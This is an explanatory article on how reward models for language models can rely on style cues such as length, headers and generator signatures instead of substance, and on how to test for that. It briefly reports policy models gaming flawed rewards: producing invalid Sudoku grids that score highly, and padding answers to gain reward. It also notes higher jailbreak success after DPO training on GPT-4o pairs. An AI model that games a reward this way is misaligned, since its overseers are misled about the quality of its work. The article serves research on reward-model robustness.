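# Style cues as shortcuts when reward models judge responses from different language models

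## What a reward model learns, and why accuracy on new generators can mislead

A reward model reads a prompt and a language model's response, and returns a single number, the reward. The reward should predict which response people prefer or which is better. Developers use rewards where asking a person would be too slow or expensive. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, mentions their use in reinforcement learning, filtering training data and choosing among several finished responses.

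The policy model is the language model that a developer trains or steers with the rewards. A response's generator is the language model that wrote it, so the policy model is one of many generators. A reward model learns from responses by some generators and then has to score responses by others, such as a newer release, a competitor's model, or the policy model itself after training has changed how it writes. An unseen generator is one with no responses in the reward model's training data.

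A reward model can rank responses from an unseen generator correctly by relying on style cues (length, headers, bold text, lists, tone) rather than on substance, meaning what the responses say and whether that is correct and useful. This works when the cues happen to be associated with better responses from the new generator, as they were in training.

### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". People or another language model can provide the labels. For example, GPT-4o judged about 270,000 pairs in the Tulu preference mix, a collection that Malik and colleagues use.

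To turn such labels into a score, most developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the chosen response has reward $r_1$ and the rejected one $r_2$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins is

$$p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

and the loss for that pair is $-\log p$. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

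If the chosen response gets a reward of 2 and the rejected one gets 1, the gap is 1, so $p$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the rewards swapped, $p$ is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal rewards give a $p$ of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, which is where a model starts before it has learned to tell the responses apart.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. The slope of the loss has size $1 - p$, which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Once the model confidently ranks a pair correctly, for whatever reason, that pair has almost no further influence on training.

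### Accuracy and best-of-N

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs, usually pairs kept out of training, in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a definition that counts a tie as half a success. For a set $S$ of prompts $x$ with chosen responses $y^+$ and rejected responses $y^-$,

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \left(\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)]\right).$$

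Guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy. Most of RewardBench 2 involves picking the one right response out of four, so guessing there gives 25%. Scoring the better response 0.01 higher counts as much toward accuracy as scoring it 5 higher.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without retraining the generator. A reward model's accuracy helps predict how well this works. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the results of choosing among 16 responses. But one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all of those responses, so the correlation doesn't show whether accuracy predicts results when the generator changes. Flaws in the reward model also have a larger effect as N grows. If the reward model overrates long responses, a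 larger sample is more likely to contain a very long one, and the developer will keep it.

### How a shortcut gets in

A cheaper alternative to paying for human comparisons is to label a strong generator's response as chosen and a weak generator's response as rejected. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset does this, with GPT-4's responses as chosen and LLaMA-13B's as rejected.

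GPT-4's responses are probably better on the whole than LLaMA-13B's, but they also differ in each model's regular habits. A model's full set of such habits is its generator signature. Signatures are strong enough that a classifier in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) identified the right generator among eight 75.5% of the time on unfamiliar prompt sets, compared with 12.5% by chance. A reward model can lower its loss by using any part of the signature that correlates with the chosen label, just as it can by using real quality.

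Suppose the strong generator wrote the chosen response in 90% of the pairs, and it always uses headers while the weak one never does. A reward model that ignores content and adds 2.2 to the score of any response with headers will give that response a 0.9 probability of being preferred. It ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, and its average loss is 0.33, less than half the starting value. On the correctly ranked pairs, the slope of the loss has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, so they now do little to teach the model anything else. The misranked 10% still have a strong effect on training, which is one reason that real reward models need not end up as pure header detectors. But when the strong generator wrote every chosen response, as in orca_dpo_pairs, there are no misranked pairs to correct the model's reliance on headers.

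Headers here are a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the available data but fails once it is no longer linked to quality. Real preference data contain stranger shortcuts. In a set of mathematics pairs, *UNMASK* (2026) found that the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 22.7.

Wang and colleagues took six language models of about seven to eight billion parameters and built preference pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in several ways. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model wrote all the responses, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the pairs the model wrote itself. Jailbreaks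 (prompts written to get round safety training) succeeded far more often against the models trained on GPT-4o pairs than against those trained on their own responses.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial features that separate GPT-4o's text from their own. That is plausible, since a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses by a wide margin, but the loss curve alone doesn't establish it. Loss would also collapse if GPT-4o's responses were plainly better, and text unlike a model's own writing may train it badly for other reasons. The experiment also used direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than training a separate reward model on these pairs. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy model itself and treats the change in a response's probability as its reward.

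Reward models mostly can't use this shortcut when the data come from a single generator. For example, one 52-billion-parameter model wrote most of the responses in Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, so a reward model can't predict the label there from the difference between two generators' signatures, though it can still use length.

### High accuracy with the wrong rule

A test on held-out pairs won't expose the shortcut if those pairs come from the same sources as the training data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, showed this with Sudoku grids, where anyone can check the true answer. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a completed grid was valid and used its output as the reward. In 99.9% of the invalid training grids, the last nine numbers contained a repeat, so checking only those numbers was almost enough to tell valid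 grids from invalid ones. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids.

Then they trained a policy model on that reward. Early in training it mostly wrote grids with no repeat at the end, and 92.8% of those grids were invalid, yet their average reward was 0.983 out of 1. In a second experiment, 500 mislabelled grids among a million were enough to teach the classifier a shortcut. All 500 ended in 7, and the classifier passed every one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, even though it scored 99.3% on held-out data.

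These are toy classifiers of single outputs, and a planted cue is cleaner than anything in chat data. Still, they show that held-out accuracy can fail to reveal which rule a classifier has learned, because the held-out grids shared the cue with the training grids. Benchmarks for reward models can have the same defect. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that benchmark makers often save money by taking the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model.

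### Why accuracy might hold on an unseen generator

The policy model in the Sudoku experiment was an unseen generator, and in its output the cue no longer predicted response quality. Other new generators may preserve the cue, in which case testing on them would not reveal that a reward model relies on it.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the attributes of a response into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes, and that this dependence would stay the same with another generator or labeller, whereas correlations with spurious attributes may or may not change. A reward model that relies on causal attributes should therefore stay accurate on a new generator, but a model that relies on spurious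 ones may also stay accurate if their correlations happen to hold.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a direct version of the test under what they call response shift, where the prompts keep the same distribution but the responses come from a new source. They trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with responses from many language models, and tested on new responses that two versions of LLaMA3-8B generated for its validation prompts. A separately trained reward model ranked these responses more accurately than the implicit reward from DPO did. But GPT-4 labelled the new pairs under the same protocol used for the UltraFeedback labels. If GPT-4 favours some style, that preference affects both the training and test labels, so a reward model that had learned it would keep its accuracy.

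*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reward model that did well on held-out pairs from its own dataset, HelpSteer3, and much worse on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The prompts, response styles and annotation rules all changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to new generators alone. Accuracy that holds is harder to interpret than a visible drop, because it has several possible explanations.

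The reward model may track substance. Correct and useful responses then win whoever wrote them.

Alternatively, the unseen generators could plausibly share the old style cue, and the cue could still favor the right choice. If the stronger models of one year and the next both write long, well-formatted responses, a reward model that learned to prefer such responses will keep picking the stronger model, and that will usually be correct.

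An unseen generator may also be closely related to one that supplied chosen responses in training, and its text may earn reward by resembling that family's output in ways no list of style cues would capture. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the output of their own base model or its relatives, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found weak correlations between reward and resemblance to particular language models. Familiarity can keep accuracy up only if the better response in each test pair also tends to be the more familiar one.

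A mixture is the likeliest case. Hardly anyone thinks that a good reward model ignores content, or that it is blind to presentation.

### What happens when the cue is reversed

These explanations predict the same results on ordinary test pairs but different results on pairs in which the style cue favours the worse response. To build such a pair, the tester rewrites the better response in the style the reward model disfavours and the worse response in the style it favours, without changing the substance of either.

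| Why accuracy held on the unseen generator | What reversing the cue should do |
|---|---|
| The reward model tracks substance | Accuracy stays about where it was |
| The new generators share the old style cue | Accuracy drops, and falls below 50% if the cue did all the work |
| The better responses resemble a familiar family | Accuracy may barely move if the edit changes only length or headers; it drops if the better response comes from the unfamiliar family |
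| A mixture | Accuracy drops where the two responses are close in substance and holds where they are far apart |

The row on familiar families is easy to misread. Removing the headers from a response leaves its word choice and sentence patterns in place, so a reward model that relies on familiarity can pass a test on headers and appear to judge substance.

Suppose a reward model responds to both substance and style, and the better response gains $a$ in reward over the worse one from its substance and $b$ from its style. The reward gap is then $a + b$. If the style cue is reversed so that it favors the worse response, the gap becomes $a - b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, the gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4 and the predicted probability that the better response is preferred falls from 0.83 to 0.60, but accuracy doesn't change because the ranking is still correct. With $a = 0.5$, the gap goes from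 1.1 to −0.1, and the reward model picks the worse response. Accuracy on a test set full of easy pairs can therefore hide a sizeable dependence on style. It helps to examine the reward gaps as well, and to include pairs whose responses differ only a little in quality.

The tester also has to know whether the reward model favours or penalises the cue. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers to mathematics questions, while several newer ones penalised them. Lengthening the worse response would therefore expose the older model's bias but make the newer ones look more accurate than they are.

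The first step is to decide when a preference for style is an error. The tests then run roughly from easiest to most demanding. The first tests measure how generators differ and how well length and other simple cues predict the labels. The next use pairs with controlled style, edits to one feature at a time, and regression on pairwise choices. Later tests make comparisons within and across generators, then look for resemblance to a model family. The last step is to apply corrections and check that removing one bias has not introduced another.

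## Deciding when a preference for style is an error

Reversing a style cue can show that a reward model depends on style, but not whether that dependence is a mistake. Suppose a reward model scores a recipe with numbered steps above the same recipe in one long paragraph. Most cooks would probably prefer the numbered version too. But if the reward should measure only the recipe's accuracy, the numbering should make no difference. The tester therefore has to decide what the reward should measure before choosing a test.

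### If the target is human preference

Headings help readers find the part that matters, and a fuller explanation can save a follow-up question, so it is reasonable for presentation to win votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses and vote for one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write that for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and they estimate the effect of style separately rather than dismissing it.

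A reward model that ignores presentation may predict such votes badly. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the drop in accuracy on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions on any topic. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice on 62.2% of pairs. Training on pairs balanced for length lowered agreement to 59.1%. ODIN, which splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part, lowered it to 57.9%. Some of the drop may have occurred because these methods discarded content along with length.

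"Human preference" also depends on whose preferences are measured. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of the 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. On average, these rankings had a correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry ratings. Such a large gap from the same votes suggests that much of the disagreement is noise, since 25 votes can't reliably order 20 models. Still, it would be rash to assume that everyone has the same preference for length.

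If voters really prefer a style, they apply that preference to every pair, whichever models wrote the responses. A reward model that has learned the preference can therefore stay accurate on unseen generators for a legitimate reason. That reason is missing if the reward model favors headers only because the strong generator in its training data happened to use them.

### If the target is correctness

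On one view, a preference for style is an error whenever it reverses a judgment about content. A wrong proof is still wrong if it has neat headings, but readers who can't check it may well judge it by them. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe length bias as confusing verbosity with quality. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also says that length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless a response is.

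Practical evidence also supports distrusting style. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policy models on a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from learned rewards. Either the extra length carried useful content, or the evaluation was also biased towards length.

For grade-school mathematics, Fein and colleagues want no length-driven differences in reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. They don't ask for this neutrality everywhere. Removing all length-driven differences is a stricter condition than keeping wrong answers below right ones. Suppose a short right answer gets a reward of 3, a verbose right answer 3.5 and a verbose wrong answer 2. The wrong answer ranks below both right ones, which is all that someone ranking answers needs. But verbosity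 still adds half a point, and a policy model trained on these rewards could learn to pad its answers.

Correctness is a less useful test when there is no answer key. Many responses can satisfy a request for advice, and some are better because they cover more. A tester who wants to count this broader coverage as substance needs a way to distinguish useful length from padding.

### When the worth of length depends on the prompt

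Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, model the quality of a response $z$ to a prompt $x$, as a judge $e$ sees it, as

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but by definition not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response. It is measured with conditional entropy and tends to grow with length.

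They tested this with GPT-4 as the judge, comparing altered GPT-4 responses with its ordinary ones on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Pasting the same response three times added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised the win rate, and asking it to be concise lowered it. They also had GPT-4 write to fixed word ranges:

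| Length of response | Win rate against ordinary responses (average 364 words) |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 67.0% |

The win rate fell in the last range even though information mass was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, but they infer this from the win rate rather than measuring desirability separately. The decomposition fits partly because any change that information mass doesn't explain can be attributed to desirability.

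Hu and colleagues also found that, on average, ten reward models all scored detailed responses higher than ordinary ones, and ordinary responses higher than concise ones. They call this length bias, but by their own reasoning it need not be a bias, because the detailed responses contained more information.

Padding and truncating responses can help separate the two explanations. A judge that looks only at length and a judge of quality both prefer the original to a truncated response, but only the first has a reason to prefer a padded response to the original. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested both changes on five language model judges. Three favoured padded responses, yet recognised the truncated response as worse in 88% to 100% of cases. A fourth leaned slightly against padding and recognised truncation 96% of the time. The results show that a judge can prefer longer responses and still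 recognise when one is incomplete, although these judges were not reward models.

Bu and colleagues argue that the right amount of length depends on the question. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" invites a longer answer than a question about what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model therefore adjusts the contribution of length to the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

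Here $q$ is a quality score trained to be uncorrelated with length, $\ell$ is a length score, and the weight $w$ depends only on the prompt. The combined score reached 63.2% accuracy on WebGPT, a point above the ordinary reward model. On Stack Exchange questions it reached 59.1%, against 60.7% for the ordinary model, and it also fell slightly short with two other base models. It beat both methods of removing length every time, so adapting to the prompt recovered much of the accuracy that those methods lost.

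The evidence that the prompt determines whether a preference for length is an error is weaker than the examples suggest. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer response won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did, without classifying the prompt itself. By these definitions, a rule that always picks the longer response would be right on every length-sensitive pair and wrong on every length-neutral one. Their comparison of four Reddit forums is more direct evidence, though four is a small number. The adaptive model's dependence on length followed the correlation between length and human ratings in each forum more closely than the alternatives' did.

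### Spurious and structurally relevant features

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that makes the choice of target explicit. A feature $\phi_i$ assigns a number to a prompt and response, such as a word count. $R$ is the true reward, and $\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}$, the audit distribution, is the mix of prompts and responses on which the tester takes measurements. A feature is spurious if it adds nothing to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. For a list of $K$ features, the condition amounts to

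$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}}[R \mid x,\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_K] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}}[R \mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}].$$

Otherwise the feature is structurally relevant.

Whether a preference for style counts as an error depends on the tester's choice of target $R$, feature list, and audit distribution. Headers may be structurally relevant if $R$ stands for votes but spurious if it stands for correctness. Length may add nothing when the feature list already includes completeness, but become relevant as a stand-in when completeness is missing. A feature can also be spurious on one audit distribution and relevant on another.

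Spuriousness can also be defined causally. A feature is causally spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward, so that any effect it has runs through other features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues treat this definition as the basic one and the equation as its observable counterpart. The two agree only under strong conditions, including that no unobserved cause affects both the features and the reward.

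Preference data alone can't fully show how much of a preference is caused by style and how much by content. If every longer response in the data is also more complete, a reward for length and a reward for completeness can predict the same votes, and collecting more pairs like these won't separate them. The votes also can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions. Separating the effects of style and content requires something more, such as controlled edits, independent correctness labels or further assumptions.

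Length is hard to classify. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it contributes to reward directly through comprehensiveness and indirectly through features such as hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their definition generally treats length as structurally relevant, even if part of its association with reward is undesirable.

### Confounders and mediators

Suppose answers with written-out reasoning average 300 words and are right 80% of the time, while bare answers average 100 words and are right 50% of the time. Longer answers are then right more often, but adding 200 words of filler to a bare answer doesn't make it more accurate. The reasoning is a confounder because it causes both length and correctness, which creates an association between them. Li and colleagues give step-by-step reasoning as an example of a confounder that their analysis doesn't account for.

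Now suppose the tester asks why a generator that writes out its reasoning wins more votes than one that doesn't. The reasoning makes its responses longer, and length may itself affect the votes, which would make length a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. If the tester limits every response to 100 words, the reasoning may not fit, and the 30-point advantage in correctness can disappear. Holding length fixed would then remove real quality, even though filler adds none. A statistical adjustment can make a similar mistake without shortening anything, by attributing benefits of the reasoning to length.

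The two ways of holding length fixed are not interchangeable. According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), comparing cases that happen to share a mediator's value differs from setting the mediator to that value, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion.

Whether AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects properly for length depends on what it is meant to measure. *RRM* (2024) describes it as a controlled direct effect, which here means a generator's advantage with length held equal. Hu and colleagues found that 25 human raters preferred GPT-4's concise responses to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled figure was 35.2%. They treat the gap as a fault in the measure, which it is if the measure should reproduce votes between responses of unequal length. But when the raters compared the concise responses with references of similar length, the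 concise ones won 29.6% of the time, much closer to the length-controlled figure.

### Choosing the criterion by use

When a reward model is used to predict votes, its preferences should match those of the people whose votes matter. A preference for a style is an error if it is stronger or weaker than theirs. Suppose a response with headers wins 55% of votes against the same response without them. A reward model that prefers the headers 80% of the time overrates them, and one that has no preference underrates them.

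When a reward model ranks answers to verifiable questions, no change in style should put a wrong answer above a right one, though style can reasonably break a tie between two right answers.

Training a policy model needs a stricter rule, because the model can change its style to raise its reward. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable affects both content quality and length, while human preference depends on content alone. The reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of content.

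In a simple version, let content quality $C$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let preference be $2C$ plus noise. The reward model receives two measurements, a content score $\hat C$ and a length $L$, each equal to $C$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. If $C$ is also normal, the best estimate of $2C$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}\hat C + \tfrac{2}{3}L$, with a mean squared error of 1.33. Ignoring length raises the error to 2. A reward model that only predicts votes on existing responses should therefore use length. But a policy model that pads its responses by three units of length gains 2 points of reward without improving the content.

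A training reward should rise with a change of style only if the developer would want the policy model to make that change routinely. Extra length can pass this test if it answers more of the question, but not if it is padding. The same caution applies to best-of-N sampling with a large N.

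## Measuring how generators differ in style

A style cue can help a reward model choose between two responses only if they differ in that cue. After deciding what the reward should measure, the tester therefore needs to measure how the generators in the training data differ in style from one another and from the unseen generator. The tester can tabulate visible features such as length and headers, or train a classifier to identify the generator from its text. The classifier can pick up habits that nobody thought to tabulate.

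### Tabulating visible features

All the generators should answer the same prompts, since otherwise a difference in topic could look like a difference in style. They should also answer each prompt several times, to show how much each generator's own responses vary. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 language models in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They removed style and formatting instructions from 300 open-ended prompts, discarded broken responses, and kept the 279 prompts for which every model still had at least 30 responses.

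Code can count most of the features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French chatbot arena, uses text-matching patterns to count headers, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji, and measures length in tokens, the word pieces that language models process. Measuring tone requires more judgment. Qiu and colleagues used an existing classifier to score emotion, and had a language model check whether each response opened with a stock phrase such as "Sure!" or closed with one such as "I hope this helps".

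They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. For length, the distance between two responses is the difference in characters. For a yes-or-no feature such as headers, the average distance is the share of pairs in which only one response has the feature. To compare features with different units, they computed

$$N = \frac{D_{\mathrm{random}} - D_{\mathrm{inter}}}{D_{\mathrm{random}} - D_{\mathrm{intra}}},$$

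where $D_{\mathrm{intra}}$ is the average distance between responses from the same model, $D_{\mathrm{inter}}$ the average between different models, and $D_{\mathrm{random}}$ the average for pairs drawn at random across all prompts and models. An $N$ of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an $N$ of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do. For headers, $N$ is (0.507 − 0.404)/(0.507 − 0.080), or 0.24.

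| Feature | Distance within a model | Distance between models | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 486 characters | 1,511 characters | 0.43 |
| Any list | 7.2% of pairs | 16.1% | 0.70 |
| Any bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% | 0.36 |
| Any header | 8.0% | 40.4% | 0.24 |
| Stock opening | 6.8% | 32.4% | 0.12 |
| Stock closing | 10.0% | 30.4% | 0.10 |

These generators differ in their use of headers much more often than in their use of lists, so a reward model's preference for headers could affect more comparisons between them than a preference for lists. All 18 are small or lightweight models, though, so the largest models may differ in other ways.

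Such a table also goes out of date. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. The distance between models fell by 40% in their use of lists, but rose by 32% in length and 169% in their use of stock closings.

### Training a classifier to identify the generator

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained such a classifier on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote 11,000 responses to prompts from UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, with 10,000 used for training and 1,000 for validation. Sun and colleagues started from LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn texts into vectors, added a layer with one output per generator, and fine-tuned the classifier on the first 512 tokens of each response.

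The classifier identified the right generator for 97.1% of the validation responses, compared with 20% by chance. When it chose between only two of the models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. Accuracy was 96.3% for four smaller chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), compared with 25% by chance. Classifiers for these four models were right at least 88% of the time on prompts from a different dataset, so they had not simply learned what each model says about UltraChat's topics.

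The classifier was less accurate at identifying which model wrote a response when the models were closely related. Its accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, where chance would be 25%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found a similar gap with a simpler classifier, which identified the model family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6%.

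Sun and colleagues also tried to tell apart responses that Llama 3.1 8B had written under different sampling settings. For pairs of sampling methods, accuracy was between 50% and 59.6%, where chance is 50%. For five temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, accuracy was 37.9%, where chance is 20%. They call this only marginally above chance, although it is nearly double. Still, responses were much harder to tell apart by sampling setting than by model.

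### What survives when length, format and wording change

To locate the signature, Sun and colleagues limited the information available to the classifier. In two tests they added an instruction to the prompt, either to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words or to use plain text without bold, lists or other markdown. In the other tests they altered finished responses, using another language model to produce the paraphrases, translations and summaries.

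| What the classifier saw | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four smaller models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Responses under the length limit | – | 93.0% |
| Responses under the formatting ban | – | 91.4% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markdown | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
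| Markdown only, with all other text masked | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Markdown alone is quite a strong clue to which model wrote a response, but removing it lowers accuracy only a little because the words carry much of the same information. A simple classifier that saw only single words and two-word phrases told the five chat models apart with 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token alone gave roughly 50% accuracy.

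Formatting habits may also leave traces in a model's prose when formatting is banned. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that the overuse of em dashes is one such trace, because a model that cannot use bullets or headings marks its structure with punctuation instead.

Sun and colleagues concluded from the results for paraphrases and translations that meaning also carries part of the signature, for example in what a model mentions. That is probably right, since even the summaries gave accuracy well above chance. But a paraphrase can keep the length, layout and order of the original, so the 91% to 92% accuracy can't all be credited to meaning.

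*Every Model Leaves a Trace* separates these possibilities better by combining the changes. Its eight generators include Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. A classifier with access to layout, grammar, wording and meaning identified the generator of 81.4% of the original responses, compared with 12.5% by chance. Full paraphrasing lowered this to 71.9%. Removing the openings, closings, formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered it to 67.0%, and doing both lowered it to 55.9%. The accuracy of a classifier that used only layout, length, punctuation and repetition fell by a larger proportion, from 52.4% to 23.1%.

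Controlling length and markdown can still leave most of the signature available to a reward model. The classifier for the four smaller models kept 95% of its margin over chance under the length limit and 93% under the formatting ban. Sun and colleagues didn't combine the two instructions. The harsher clean-up in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* left 79% of the margin, though it didn't make the responses equal in length.

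These percentages measure the information left in the text. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each altered version, so it could learn whatever clues remained. A reward model trained on ordinary responses is not retrained when a tester rewrites its inputs, so a rewrite may disrupt its use of the signature more than these percentages suggest.

### Newer models

The classifier in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* had to choose among eight generators after training on 799 prompts, while Sun and colleagues' classifier chose among five after training on 10,000. Given these differences, the newer classifier's lower accuracy of 81.4% doesn't mean that models have grown more alike.

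In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) tried to identify five deployed systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok, from their answers about brands and gifts. Many Gemini answers stopped mid-sentence because of a cap on output length, and a classifier could have recognised Gemini by that alone. Żatuchin therefore cut every answer to its first 800 characters. Accuracy was still 97.8%, and it was 95.8% using only 24 formatting statistics.

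That is far above the 73.1% that Sun and colleagues got from markdown, but the systems had not all answered the same prompts under the same conditions. When Żatuchin tested the classifier on answers collected with web search switched on, it recognised none of Grok's 120 answers. It had evidently learned some features that came from how the answers were collected. A tester should use the same output cap, tools and prompts for every generator, and keep all responses to a given prompt together in either the training or the test data.

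In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one text and asked which model had written it, without training a classifier or providing a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 20% of the others.

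They also collected the reasons that the language models gave, keeping those that came up much more often for one company than for the rest:

- **GPT:** hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms, and one-line paragraphs in stories.
- **Claude:** charitable treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings, and dashes with spaces around them.
- **Gemini:** stacked adjectives, intensifiers, stock clichés, and invented sources and quotations in news articles.

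Models' explanations of their answers don't always reflect the true reasons, so these profiles are more useful for deciding what to measure than as measurements. They also describe articles and stories, and the models' habits may differ in chat. Sun and colleagues used language models to describe the 2024 chat responses. In those descriptions, GPT-4o's responses were detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude's were concise and plain.

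Some of these traits concern substance. Inventing a quotation in a news article is a weakness whatever the style, and admitting a gap in the evidence is often a strength. A generator's signature includes its regular strengths and weaknesses, so a reward model that responds to part of the signature may be judging quality correctly.

### Unseen generators with familiar styles

An unseen generator can still write much like one in the training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's. A classifier separated the two copies' output with 98.9% accuracy, so each copy had taken on some of its source's style. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time.

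Something similar may have happened between commercial models. Desai and colleagues report that their three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's claims that both companies trained models on Claude's output, but it doesn't prove them. The detectors also attributed texts from other companies' models to Claude, often without finding Claude's usual traits. They did find some of those traits, including the dry wit, in the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

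A model trained on another model's output can still be distinguished from it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* compared three smaller models with the larger models whose output they were trained on, and its classifier told them apart with 75% to 99.6% accuracy, where chance would be 50%.

A tester can check which familiar generator a new one most resembles by training a classifier only on generators from the reward model's training data, then running it on the new generator's responses. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok-2, it assigned 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to GPT-4o. The classifier has to pick one of the generators it was trained on, so a high share shows which one is most similar but not how similar it is. If the classifier assigns most responses to a generator that usually supplied the chosen response in the reward model's training data, the reward model's accuracy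 on the new generator is weak evidence that it judges substance.

### From a signature to a shortcut

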